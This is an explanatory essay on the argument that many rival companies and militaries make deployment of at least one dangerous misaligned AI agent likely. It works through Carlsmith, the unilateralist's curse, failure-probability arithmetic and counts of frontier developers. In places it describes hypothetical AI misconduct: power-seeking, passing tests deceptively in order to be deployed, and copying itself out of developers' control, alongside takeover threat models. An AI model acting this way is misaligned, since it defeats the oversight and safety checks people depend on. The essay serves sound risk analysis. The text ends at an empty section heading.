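# Whether AI development by many rival companies and militaries makes at least one dangerous agent likely

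## What does the argument claim, and where does it come from?

Several companies are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) that does intellectual work better than people do and carries out long tasks with little supervision. Researchers disagree about whether humans could keep control of such systems, and the worst outcome they discuss is human extinction. Much of the debate is about whether the makers of a single system can give it the goals they want and tell whether they have succeeded. A different argument is about the number of makers. If many companies and militaries can build AI agents smarter than humans, have reasons to use them, and continue to do so for decades, then at least one will probably release a dangerous agent, however careful the others are.

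No single text is the canonical source, and proponents differ on details, but the argument comes down to five premises:

1. It is possible to build agents smarter than humans.
2. Over time, many actors will become able to build them.
3. Some of those actors will have strong reasons to deploy them.
4. A safe agent is harder to build than a merely useful one.
5. Not every actor will be careful enough, or hold back.

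Proponents infer from these premises that at least one actor is likely to deploy a dangerous agent. No actor has to be reckless by ordinary standards, because even a small yearly chance of failure at each developer makes at least one failure likely over enough developers and years, provided the failures are at least partly independent.

### The terms

An actor is any company, military, government or other group that can decide on its own to build or deploy an advanced AI agent. Actors are much like households on a street in a dry summer, where anyone can light a bonfire without asking the neighbours, so the whole street's safety depends on the least careful household.

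An agent is an AI system that plans and acts towards goals over many steps with little human direction. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, illustrates this kind of planning with a person in New York who wants to be in San Francisco, works out how to get there, and goes. A program that writes a good business plan on request is not yet an agent, because an agent must choose its own actions based on the results it expects.

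A misaligned agent pursues goals, or uses means, that its developers and users did not intend. Carlsmith distinguishes this from incompetence by comparing an employee who steals from the company with one who gives a bad presentation. The thief may be very competent. A trading program that loses money because it misjudged a share price is incompetent rather than misaligned. A dangerous agent is misaligned and also at least as capable as humans in the skills that bring power, such as planning, persuasion, hacking and research.

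An AI system is deployed when it gains real influence on the world. A company can deploy an agent by selling it or by using it inside the firm. An agent that breaks out of a test environment also counts, which Carlsmith calls "unintentional deployment". Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, extend the idea to a system that is harmless when it goes into service and becomes dangerous later, so there may be no point at which anyone decides to take the risk.

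### Building, deploying, and catastrophe

Three claims are easy to confuse: that someone will build an agent smarter than humans, that someone will deploy a dangerous one, and that a catastrophe will follow. Each needs different support. Developers might build such agents and find that they behave as intended. They might also deploy a dangerous one, notice, and shut it down after some damage and a scandal. The five premises address the first two claims but not whether a catastrophe will follow.

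Carlsmith separates the steps of his argument into six premises, all about the period up to 2070, and gives each its own probability. The first four are that it becomes possible and affordable to build capable, planning agents that understand what power would do for them; that there are strong incentives to build them; that agents that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than agents that would but still look attractive to deploy; and that some deployed agents do seek power, causing more than a trillion dollars of damage in total. The last two are that this scales up until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power, and that such a loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. After his chapter on deployment, he calls it "a further question" whether the agents' efforts succeed. For example, a laboratory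 can switch off a system it catches trying to open a Bitcoin wallet, but a system that has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers is harder to stop.

Other writers combine the steps. Among the very powerful systems they study, Critch and Krueger use "misaligned" only for those that humanity could not survive, so deploying a misaligned system means extinction by definition. That definition is legitimate, but a reader can accept that somebody will eventually deploy a badly behaved agent without accepting any claim about extinction.

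### From Vinge to Carlsmith

The worry that humans could lose control of machines is older than the argument that many rival developers make a dangerous agent likely. Alan Turing wrote in 1951, in a passage that Critch and Krueger quote, that he expected thinking machines to take control at some stage. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in 1960 about machines too fast for their owners to interrupt. Neither passage mentions rival developers.

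Competition is central to Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993). Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, presented the original version at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. He expected greater-than-human intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030 and asked whether humanity could avoid it. He answered that if it can happen, it will, even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it. He argued that each advance brings such a large economic and military advantage that "forbidding such things merely assures that someone else will get them first". He also considered building rules into the machine, but thought that rules strict enough to work would leave it clearly less able than an unrestricted one, and that competition between humans would then favour the more dangerous model. This is an early form of the claim that safety and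 usefulness conflict.

Vinge's remark about bans has a gap. A ban in one country may well give another the lead, but Vinge supposes that all governments are afraid. In that case, the "someone else" has to be a government that cheats or a group that no government can police. Whether such an actor exists depends on how much money, skill and equipment the work takes, which Vinge doesn't estimate. He also argues only that somebody will build the technology, and leaves open how bad the result would be, with extinction as one possibility.

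In a 2011 extended abstract, Shulman and Armstrong discussed an arms race between states towards an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems become good enough at AI research to design their own successors and progress speeds up sharply. The philosopher David Chalmers had pointed out that humanity might be able to set off such an explosion and choose not to. Shulman and Armstrong replied that a race could override that choice, because the winner would gain so much. A state a few months ahead when the explosion begins might soon be many technological generations ahead, far enough to disarm its nuclear rivals. For comparison, the first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs between 1945 and 1964, at intervals of three to eight years. A lead large enough to overpower all rivals is usually called a decisive strategic advantage.

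The benefits of winning would go mainly to the winner, but an accident would threaten everyone, so each state has reason to accept more danger than all of them together would want. Shulman and Armstrong add a selection effect, in which the states that estimate the risk as lowest, or care least about it, are more likely to take the lead.

They concede that humanity very probably could avoid these accidents, given plenty of time and a careful, centralised effort. They see haste as the problem. They also think that states would gain more from a treaty on AI than they did from nuclear treaties, though inspectors would find AI research much harder to verify than work that needs rare radioactive material.

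This argument differs somewhat from the one with five premises. Here, rivals add risk by making the leader hurry, and the race ends if the winner gains a monopoly. In the five-premise argument, rivals add risk because many actors over decades create more chances for failure. Both effects could be real, but they can hardly both operate at full strength, because an early monopoly would leave fewer of those chances.

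Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), emphasizes the spread of the technology. In MIRI's edition of *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons for pessimism about artificial general intelligence (AGI), he predicts that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. He argues that chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms, so if one developer refrains from building AGI, another will build it. If all the large developers refrain together, they only gain time until weaker actors catch up, unless progress in both hardware and software stops worldwide.

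Yudkowsky also argues that building a weak, safe AI would not help. A sponge is safe, he says, but building one does not stop a less careful laboratory from destroying the world six months later. He concludes that the first to build a powerful AI must use it to prevent everyone else from building a misaligned one, and that no AI weak enough to be harmless could do this. His usual example is a system that could destroy all the world's graphics processors, the chips on which AI runs, though he says he does not advocate this.

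Yudkowsky doesn't derive the two years or the five actors, though much depends on them. He also uses the multiple actors for a narrower purpose than the five premises suggest. He believes that with present methods almost any attempt at a sufficiently powerful system ends with everyone dead, so a single developer would be enough. The others matter because they make abstention futile. This version is of little use to someone who puts the risk of one careful attempt at, say, one in a thousand, and who therefore has to ask how many attempts there will be and how careful they will be.

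Shulman and Armstrong had written about states. A reader who commented on their abstract mentioned IBM and asked whether a corporate arms race might deserve consideration too. *Deadly by Default*, a primer that a MIRI employee wrote in his own name, makes the corporate version of the argument. Each time a developer makes its system stronger, more general or cheaper to run, a new market opens, so there is always more money to be made by continuing. If one developer declines the next step, another will usually take it. The primer adds that developers can be careless without realizing it, because people with so much to gain are good at persuading themselves that the danger is still some way off. Its author thinks restraint is possible, but he considers the developers very unlikely to stop on their own and places his hopes in governments.

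### Carlsmith on the number of actors

The most careful statement of the argument is a short passage in Carlsmith's report under the heading "Number of relevant actors". Carlsmith argues that once some actors can create these agents, a growing number around the world will probably become able to, unless someone actively prevents it. Without much coordination, those actors will differ in their beliefs, values and incentives, so even if many are adequately cautious, some plausibly won't be. A developer may be overconfident about its own system or dismiss the harm that a misaligned one could do. It may also care more about profit and power than about costs to society, or work beyond the reach of regulators and courts.

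In a footnote, Carlsmith mentions the winner's curse as an analogy. The highest bidder at an auction tends to be the one who has most overestimated the item's value, and similarly the developer that goes ahead will often be the one that has most underestimated the danger. He adds that work on safety takes effort away from capability, so actors who skimp on safety may pull ahead, and the most powerful systems may end up with the least responsible owners. He also notes that responsibility tends to go together with money and talent, which pushes in the other direction.

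One of his caveats concerns correlation. If it turns out to be easy to make these agents safe, nearly every developer will do it, and a hundred developers will be hardly more dangerous than one. Having more developers raises the risk only to the extent that safety takes real caution, which some will lack. The number of developers also matters little if they all train their agents by one method that has a hidden flaw, because they would fail together and the first developer was already likely to fail. Risk that actors share through a common cause is called correlated risk, and the argument from numbers weakens as correlated risk makes up more of the total.

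His other caveat is that the same abstract reasoning applies to drug companies, which compete hard and profit from being first. Yet there has been no race to the bottom on drug safety, possibly because market forces, regulation and legal liability have raised minimum standards. He writes that what happens with AI is an empirical question too. The caveat is serious, because an argument that predicts disaster wherever rivals sell something hazardous would have predicted many disasters that did not occur. But the comparison is imperfect. Most familiar technologies became safe through a long run of accidents, and AI may leave less room to learn from mistakes. Carlsmith observes elsewhere in the report that a collapsed bridge does limited harm and stays where it is, whereas an agent that seeks power may get harder to stop as it goes, more like an engineered virus.

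Critch and Krueger show why counting only careless developers may understate the risk. Even if most of the field learns to align its systems easily, they point out, a few people who are indifferent, malicious or confused could still deploy a lethal one. Hackers or an army could steal a system from a team that was studying its risks responsibly. In another scenario, one group runs an AI system that manages machine-learning development and is harmless because it lacks some key ability. A second group publishes an algorithm, and the system learns of it and acquires that ability, becoming a dangerous system that neither group built. Critch and Krueger present these as scenarios to guard against and expressly decline to say how likely they are.

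### Where the argument can fail

Two of the premises are technical: agents smarter than humans are possible, and safe ones are harder to build than useful ones. Carlsmith supports the second with the familiar point that it is easier to build a plane that flies than one that flies safely in all conditions. He adds problems specific to AI, including that developers poorly understand how their trained systems work and that a capable agent with the wrong goals might behave well in tests in order to be deployed.

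One objection is that agents must already behave fairly well to be useful, since nobody will buy a cleaning robot that kills the cat. The remaining worry is that an agent could pass every test its makers think of and still be unsafe, but the gap between passing those tests and being safe could turn out to be narrow. Part of the case that misaligned agents are dangerous is also disputed. Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that agents with a wide range of goals will tend to seek power, but Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that the leading theorems face five challenges. If he is right, the informal reasoning remains but lacks the support of a proof.

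The premises about reasons to deploy and about holding back concern incentives and restraint, so no discovery in computer science would settle them. Carlsmith says that if engineers could not build planes that stay up, we would expect people not to fly, rather than constant crashes. The spread of the ability to build such agents depends partly on the cost of chips and the pace of research, and partly on what governments and companies choose to sell, publish or keep secret.

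The argument needs all five premises, so it fails if any one of them is false. The premises about actors are hard to refute because they cover only "some" actors, or "not every" actor. Anyone who denies that somebody will be careless has to claim that every capable developer will be careful for decades. But the argument also needs at least one actor who can build these agents, wants to deploy them and is careless, all at the same time. The premises don't guarantee that these traits will occur together. If the careless actors are mostly the ones without the money and talent, such an actor could take much longer to appear than the premises alone suggest.

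## How does the chance of at least one failure grow with the number of actors and years?

The step from small yearly risks to a likely failure is simple arithmetic. Suppose n actors can each deploy a dangerous agent, and each does so with chance p in any given year. This p is the per-actor risk. An actor gets through one year without a failure with chance 1 − p. The chances of independent events multiply, so if one year has no bearing on the next, the actor gets through T years with chance (1 − p)^T. If the actors are independent of one another too, all n of them get through with chance (1 − p)^(nT). The chance of at least one failure is the remainder:

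1 − (1 − p)^(nT)

Ten actors over thirty years make 300 actor-years. If p, the chance that a given actor fails in a given year, is 1%, the chance that none of them fails is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the chance of at least one failure is about 95%. If p is 0.1%, the chance of at least one failure falls to about 26%. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured p for any AI developer.

| Yearly per-actor risk | 1 actor, 30 years | 10 actors, 30 years | 100 actors, 30 years |
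|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26% | 95% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 0.3% | 3% | 26% |

The chance of at least one failure can be estimated from the expected number of failures, which is the number of actors times the number of years times p, each actor's yearly chance of failure. If the expected number is 0.3, the chance of at least one failure is 26%. If it is 1, the chance is 63%, and if it is 3, the chance is 95%. If there are ten times as many actors but each has one-tenth the yearly risk, the chance of at least one failure stays about the same. To keep that chance below 5% over 300 actor-years, each actor would have to keep its yearly risk below about one in 5,800.

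The formula can also convert an overall chance of failure into a yearly chance for each actor. According to The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton once put the chance that advanced AI ends humanity within thirty years at 10 to 20%. If ten actors contribute equally to that risk, each has a yearly chance of between one in 2,800 and one in 1,300 of causing extinction. But the formula counts any deployment of a dangerous agent as a failure, and people might catch most such agents in time. If one dangerous agent in ten causes extinction, Hinton's range implies a chance of about 65 to 89% of at least one dangerous agent over the same thirty years.

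This assumes that every actor has the same p, that p stays constant over time, and that failures are independent. None of these assumptions is realistic, and relaxing them can change the answer a lot.

### If the actors share a flaw

Correlated risk, the subject of Carlsmith's caveat, can roughly halve the chance of at least one failure. Suppose all the developers use one method, and nobody knows whether it is sound. p is equally likely to be 0 for everyone or 2% for everyone, so the average is still 1%. If the method is sound, there will be no failures, and if it is flawed, at least one failure in 300 actor-years is almost certain (99.8%). The overall chance of at least one failure is therefore about 50%, compared with 95% for independent actors with the same average risk.

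The expected number of failures is three in both cases, but with a shared flaw, either about six happen together or none do. The lower chance of at least one failure is better news only if one failure is about as bad as six. It should not much reassure somebody who thinks the world could contain one dangerous agent but not several.

The same effect appears whenever people are unsure about p, even if there is no hidden flaw. If p is equally likely to be 1% or 0.1% for everyone, the average of the two resulting chances of at least one failure is about 61%. Averaging the two values of p before applying the formula gives 81%, which is too high because the chance of at least one failure rises steeply at first and then flattens out near 100%. Raising p from its average to 1% therefore adds less than lowering it to 0.1% takes away. Real uncertainty is probably wider than a factor of ten. When Carlsmith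 put low-end and high-end estimates into his chain of premises, his probability of existential catastrophe by 2070 ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He adds that sampling from distributions over the probabilities narrows the range somewhat but misses certain correlations.

The possibility of a shared flaw also makes a clean record informative. If p were known to be 1%, ten safe years would not change the estimate for the eleventh. But in the example with the unknown method, five years in which none of the ten actors fails should lower the chance that the method is flawed from 50% to 27%, and ten such years should lower it to 12%. These reductions are justified only if the flaw could have caused a failure during those years. A method that fails only in agents above some level of ability would produce the same clean record as a sound method until somebody built such an agent, so the safe years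 would be evidence only about weaker systems.

### If the risk falls or rises

Developers learn, so p should change over time. A changing risk is easier to handle as a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time of a failure, given that none has happened yet. Hazards add up, and a cumulative hazard of H gives a probability of 1 − e^(−H) of at least one failure. The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives an example in which a hazard of 1% a month for a year adds up to 0.12, or a probability of about 11%.

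Ten actors at 1% a year have a joint hazard rate of about 10% a year. Over thirty years, the cumulative hazard H is 3, which gives a 95% chance of at least one failure. If the joint rate instead halves every five years, the cumulative hazard over all future years is 0.1 × 5 / ln 2, or about 0.72. The chance of at least one failure is then about 51%, even if the actors continue forever. Most of that risk falls in the first ten years, which have a 42% chance of at least one failure.

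Even a risk that people run forever can stay short of certainty, but only if the joint hazard falls fast enough to keep its sum over the years below some limit. If the hazard is half its starting value after five years, a third after ten, a quarter after fifteen and so on, the sum grows without limit. The chance of at least one failure is then 62% after thirty years and 78% after a hundred, and it slowly approaches certainty after that.

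The companion paper *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a scenario in which a year of safety research at the normal level of effort cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would otherwise have been. If the joint rate of 10% fell at that speed, the total over all time would be only about 9%. Gan fitted the speed to judgements by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts and policy proposals on AI, and he calls the numbers a scenario rather than estimates. The total could be 9% or 51%, depending on how much hazard a month of safety research removes, which Gan points out nobody has measured.

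In the scenario, however, the hazard at a given state of safety knowledge also rises as AI systems improve, because more capable systems are better able to escape control. Gan follows a developer over eighteen months, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and places three quarters of the danger in the last three months. The hazard could also rise more slowly. If the joint hazard rate stays at 1% a year, the chance of at least one failure over thirty years is 26%. If it starts at 1% and doubles every five years, the chance is 99%. Arguing from today's low risk therefore requires a view about whether the rate will rise or fall.

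### If one actor is much worse than the others

If nine actors each have a risk of 0.1% a year and a reckless tenth has 9.1%, the average is still 1%. The chance of at least one failure over thirty years is about 96%, almost the same as for ten equal actors. Without the reckless actor, it is about 24%.

If all ten actors are equally risky, removing one lowers the total only from 95% to 93%. In the unequal case, one actor accounts for nearly all the risk, and the total would still be 94% if the nine careful actors cut their risk to zero. Most of the benefit then has to come from finding the reckless actor and either stopping it or making it more careful. That may be easier than improving everyone, or much harder if the actor is a military that lets nobody inspect its work.

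The reckless actor may also become capable later than the others because it lacks money and talent. If it takes twenty years, it adds only ten years of risk, and the chance of at least one failure drops from 96% to 71%. The delay would have to last for most of the period to bring that chance near the 24% for the nine careful actors alone.

### What is a trial?

The formula counts actor-years, but it could also count models or deployments. Dividing time more finely doesn't change the result, because a risk of 1% a year is equivalent to about 0.084% a month. The result does change if someone applies a probability estimated for one unit to another without converting it. If a developer puts the risk at one in a thousand for each new model and releases three models a year, its yearly risk is about 0.3%. Ten such developers would release 900 models over thirty years, and the chance of at least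 one failure would be 59%. Mistaking the one in a thousand for a yearly risk would give 26%.

The unit also affects whether going slower helps. Gan uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between state hazard and step hazard. State hazard comes from keeping a model in service, and it builds up month by month. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model, which may behave in ways nobody has seen before, and it depends on how far capability advances, not how long the advance takes. If a developer spreads ten planned models over twenty years instead of ten, and doesn't use the extra time to learn something that makes the models safer, the step hazard stays the same and the state hazard doubles, so going slower can increase the total hazard.

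A company may run a million copies of one model, but these amount to far fewer than a million independent trials, because every copy has the same trained parameters and any flaws in them. They are still somewhat more than one trial, since the copies meet different users and situations.

The effect of adding actors depends on whether each one brings its own hazard. In the main version of Gan's model, laboratories that all devote the same share of their computing power to research divide a fixed total hazard among them, so a fourth laboratory adds danger only by making the others hurry. In another version, each laboratory brings a fixed hazard of its own. The laboratories may then slow down as more join, but the total risk still rises in the cases he calculates. Which version is closer to the truth depends on how much a later developer's work repeats an earlier one's. A company that copies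 a method already proved safe adds little risk, while one that trains a different system in secret adds nearly a full trial. The five-premise argument works only if a good number of actors are of the second kind.

Finally, the chance of failure can change as people respond to earlier attempts. *Safety Cases* (2024), a guide to how developers could justify the safety of advanced AI systems, considers the chance that at least one of several systems causes an unacceptable outcome during a period of deployment. Simple multiplication gives the wrong answer because developers who catch one system trying to copy itself out of their control will watch similar systems more closely. In the guide's extreme example, developers withdraw all their AI systems after one clear, competent attempt at catastrophe, until they have approved the safety case again. A catastrophe then happens only if an attempt succeeds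 before anybody catches one.

Suppose developers catch nine attempts out of ten. If they carry on as before each time, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 65%. If they withdraw all their systems after the first attempt they catch, the chance is 10%, however many attempts would have followed. But this assumes that one developer controls all the systems. If ten developers each apply the policy only to their own systems and ignore what happens to the others, each faces its own first attempt, and the chance that at least one succeeds is again 65%. Warnings therefore reduce the risk from large numbers only to the extent that other actors hear about them and act on them.

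Learning from the first dangerous agent cannot lower the chance of at least one, because by then one already exists. It can only affect how many follow and how much harm results. To lower that chance, developers would have to learn from something milder, such as a weaker system that misbehaves or a dangerous one caught before deployment.

### Why good intentions are not enough

The probability p need not come from greed or sloppiness, as Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They consider actors who care only about the common good, each of whom judges independently whether to take some step and can take it without the others' consent. If the step is harmful, a larger group is more likely to include someone who wrongly judges it good and goes ahead. They call this the unilateralist's curse.

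One example is the wild rabbit in Australia. In the middle of the nineteenth century, hardly any rabbits lived in the wild there, and many people could have introduced them. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who does not seem to have wished anyone ill, decided that a few could do little harm and imported a dozen or two from England. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

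In the model behind the curse, an act such as deploying a particular agent has a true value V, which is negative if the act leaves the world worse off. Each actor's estimate is V plus a random error from a normal distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. An actor goes ahead if its estimate is above zero. If V is −1, this requires an error greater than +1, which happens 16% of the time. The chance that at least one of n actors goes ahead is 1 − (1 − 0.16)^n, the earlier formula with one trial per actor. This is about 50% for four actors and 82% for ten.

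The most optimistic actor decides for everyone, even though none of these actors is biased and the average of their estimates will usually be close to the truth. In the same way, the highest bidder sets the price in the winner's curse that Carlsmith mentions. Bostrom and colleagues show how much this matters with a deliberately arbitrary rule that lets only the tallest actor decide. With five actors and V at −1, unrestricted choice leads to the harmful act 58% of the time. The tallest-decides rule reduces that to 16%, although height has nothing to do with judgement, and a majority vote reduces it to 3%.

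The curse is strongest for acts that are only somewhat bad compared with the errors people make about them. If V is −2, at least one of ten actors goes ahead 21% of the time, and if V is −3, about 1% of the time. So well-meaning developers would very rarely release an agent that is plainly lethal. The greater worry is an agent that has passed its tests and promises large benefits, but whose remaining risk is hard to estimate and could be one in ten or one in a million. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, argues that estimates differ most for small chances of enormous harm. With little past experience to go on, people have to rely on models, which give very different answers.

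People who take the danger seriously already disagree in this way. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, responds to an essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, understands Amodei to think that the right choices, mostly within the United States, could make the risks very small. Lifland thinks this would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it was possible to build AI safely. The promise may be sincere, but it depends on Anthropic's own estimate of the risk. If each developer makes the same promise, the last one still going will tend to be the one with the most optimistic estimate. That developer could still be right, so this doesn't show that Amodei is wrong.

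One limit on applying the model to AI is that it assumes each actor's errors are independent. According to *When Consensus Acquits*, a paper on collective verdicts, standard models of group judgement likewise assume that what each judge sees is independent of what the others see. But AI developers read much of the same research, so they could easily share a mistake. If half of the variance of each actor's error is common to all ten, the chance that at least one goes ahead falls from 82% to about 54%. If they share the error completely, it falls to 16%, the same as for a single actor.

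The other feature is that each actor decides once. A developer that has judged an agent too dangerous will probably judge it the same way next year, so thirty years do not necessarily give it thirty chances to be wrong. It gets a new chance when it has a new model to judge, new managers or new evidence. Using the 16% as a yearly risk in the first formula would therefore be a mistake.

### The reply that rational actors allow for the curse

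Just as a bidder who knows about the winner's curse can bid less, an actor who knows about the unilateralist's curse can demand stronger evidence before going ahead. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much stronger for a case in which good and bad projects are equally common and their values vary as much as the actors' errors in estimating them. A lone actor should go ahead when its estimate is above zero. With two actors, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and with four, for one above 1. If all four use that threshold instead of zero, the chance that a project worth −1 goes ahead falls from about 50% to about 9%. However, a project worth +1 then goes undone 6% of the time, whereas before somebody almost always did it.

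*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes the reply further, using a result about juries from *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998). In its example, each scientist in a group could publish the same risky paper. One of them is enough to make it public, so a scientist's choice matters only if all the others stay silent. A scientist who favors publishing should therefore consider what their silence would mean. If the others are following their own impressions, it would mean that they all think publishing is a bad idea, and since each of them is as likely to be right as the scientist is, the scientist should stay silent too.

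But the other scientists can reason this way too. If they would all stay silent whatever they thought, their silence is no evidence of their views, and the scientist has only a private impression to rely on, which favours publishing. The solution is for each scientist who favours publication to publish only some of the time, at the frequency that makes publishing and staying silent look equally good, given what could be inferred from the others' silence.

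In the post's example, fifteen scientists want a paper published if it is more likely to do good than harm, and each one's first impression of it is right 75% of the time. If they all act on their first impressions, someone publishes a harmful paper 99% of the time. If they reason as described, each scientist who favours publishing does so only about 15% of the time, and a harmful paper comes out about 43% of the time. Adding more scientists who reason this way hardly changes that chance, which levels off at about 42%.

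This corrects a common use of the curse, because having many actors does not by itself make the harmful act certain if they reason well and want the same thing. But 42% is still high, and the post describes such actors as "rather lousy". A majority vote among the fifteen would let the harmful paper through only about 2% of the time. A higher standard of proof also helps. If each impression is right 95% of the time and the scientists want to be 90% sure before publishing, a harmful paper comes out about 4% of the time. But they then also withhold a good paper 43% of the time, which a company with investors might find hard to accept.

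The reply assumes that the actors have the same goals. In the post, a scientist gains nothing from being the one who publishes, so it's reasonable to ignore cases in which somebody else would have published anyway. But a developer may lose customers by waiting if a rival is going to deploy, so the cases the scientist could ignore are the ones that push the developer to go ahead. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes each company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signatories may not be typical of their companies, since they chose to speak up, but they work where the decisions are made, and the situation they describe is very different from that of fifteen scientists with a common aim. Even a modest private gain can matter. If each actor in the earlier model, with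 V at −1, adds half a unit for its own benefit, one actor goes ahead 31% of the time instead of 16%, and at least one of ten does so 98% of the time instead of 82%.

The actors must also know a lot about each other. Bostrom and colleagues note that their thresholds work if every actor knows how common good and bad projects are, how large the errors are, that the errors are independent, and that the others are using the same strategy. Usually an actor also has to know or guess how many others there are. A company can count its well-known competitors but would miss a secret military project. If a rival held an agent back, the company would also have to guess whether the rival did so out of caution, which would be evidence that the agent is dangerous, or just because the agent didn't work yet.

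The experimental evidence that people reason this way is mixed. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli and colleagues, 2000), groups of three or six people in a laboratory had to reach a verdict by majority or unanimous vote. Under unanimity, many voted for the equivalent of a conviction even though their own information pointed to innocence, roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted. The verdicts of whole groups fitted the theory less well. An experiment that Holt and Sherman published in 1994, whose results appear in *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026), gives less support. A single buyer made an offer to a seller who knew what the object was worth and could accept or refuse, so the buyer had to consider what acceptance would imply about the object's value. When the winner's curse applied, buyers bid 3.78 on average, compared with about 3.00 for a fully rational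 buyer. When it did not apply, they bid 2.03, compared with a rational 2.00. The buyers could evidently handle the bidding itself, and their error was specific to the curse.

Firms with money at stake may do better. The LessWrong post cites a 2003 study by Hendricks and colleagues of federal auctions in which firms allowed for the winner's curse impressively well. But a frequent bidder can learn from the times it overpaid. A developer deciding whether to deploy the first agent of its kind has no earlier deployments to learn from, and if the agent is dangerous enough, the developer may not get to use what it learns from this one.

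### Whether the curse is really a problem

Some people think the curse is overrated. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another LessWrong post, lists forces that already stop people from acting alone, including conformity, loyalty, punishment and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things. It also names people who did good by going against those around them, such as Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman. Bostrom and colleagues concede much of this, writing that important progress often came from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries would have opposed, and that the curse may even have been good for humanity overall by offsetting too much deference.

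The objection is a good reason not to tell everybody to conform, but a weaker reason to relax about AI, because a good average record is little evidence about the rare act that nobody can undo. The post makes an exception for areas such as weapons technology, where it says people already understand the harms and altruists who act alone are at most a minor factor. If advanced AI were like that, well-meaning mistakes would add little to p, and most of the danger would come from selfish or reckless actors. The dispute between Amodei and Lifland suggests that AI isn't like that, or at least that people do not yet agree about the harms.

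Armstrong accepts the argument for the curse but thinks that society often deals with it without anyone being especially rational. He writes that any city could probably afford to cool the planet by spraying sulphates into the upper atmosphere, but that one city seems very unlikely to start over the rest of the world's objections, because governments settle such matters through long, tedious negotiations. A chemist can pass on a promising malaria drug despite a warning of side effects, because later tests are meant to catch them. Such protections tend to be missing where disasters are too rare to remember, where regulation is weak, and where a technology is new. Armstrong wrote in 2016 that future AI would meet all three conditions.

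## Who could build such an agent, now and in later decades?

The formula for the chance of at least one failure requires a number of actors, and the ten used so far was only an illustration. Researchers dispute whether any existing system is a dangerous agent, so the practical approach is to count the actors who train the best models now and those who could match them soon.

### The count at the end of 2026

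Four American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, have models at or near the frontier, the best performance that anyone has publicly shown. The research institute Epoch AI combines many standard tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By that measure, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen. On a different index, late in 2026, Anthropic's best public model scored 65 and the best Chinese model, from Moonshot AI, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Nearly all the other leading Western developers scored in between.

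At least six Chinese companies are close behind: Moonshot AI, Alibaba, Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai), DeepSeek, Tencent and Xiaomi. All six appear in *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家 on a ranking in which users choose between anonymous answers. In the third week of November, Google, Meta and Anthropic held the top ten places overall and the best Chinese model came 22nd, although a new Alibaba model came ninth for building web pages. The votes measure what users like, which is only a rough guide to ability. Companies further back include xAI, Amazon, Nvidia and the start-up Reflection in the United States, MiniMax and Baidu in China, and Mistral AI in France.

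Where to stop counting is a matter of judgement. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American "frontier champions" with a changing group of dozens in China. As a rough estimate, then, a handful of companies could build the most capable agent possible today, and between ten and a few dozen could build one as capable as the world's best a year ago.

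Militaries add less to this count than one might expect, because no military has publicly shown a model that rivals those of the leading companies. The US Department of Defense buys from these companies, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to China's army had adapted a published Meta model for military intelligence work. Israel's signals-intelligence unit has gone further towards training its own model. The Guardian reported in 2025 that the unit was building a specialised language model from intercepted Arabic conversations. Most militaries that want agents will at first deploy ones that companies build.

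*2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020), an older count, found a much larger number, with 72 active projects in 37 countries. Almost half were in the United States and five were in China. Only nine had identifiable military links, mostly through basic research. The survey covered public information, mainly in English, so the true number of projects was probably higher.

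But the survey included projects that were working on AI that can reason across many domains, even if their AI did so poorly. The largest projects had over a hundred times as many staff as the smallest. Two of the four largest were OpenAI and DeepMind (now part of Google's AI effort), and the other two were academic brain-research projects in Lausanne that have played no part in the present race. Fitzgerald and colleagues excluded from the 72 many projects that claimed to work on AGI but showed no other sign of doing so. Anthropic, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are missing from the list because they did not exist yet. So the survey is weak evidence that 72 actors could build a dangerous agent, but it suggests that a list of today's leaders will miss some of those who matter in six years.

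### What lets more actors in

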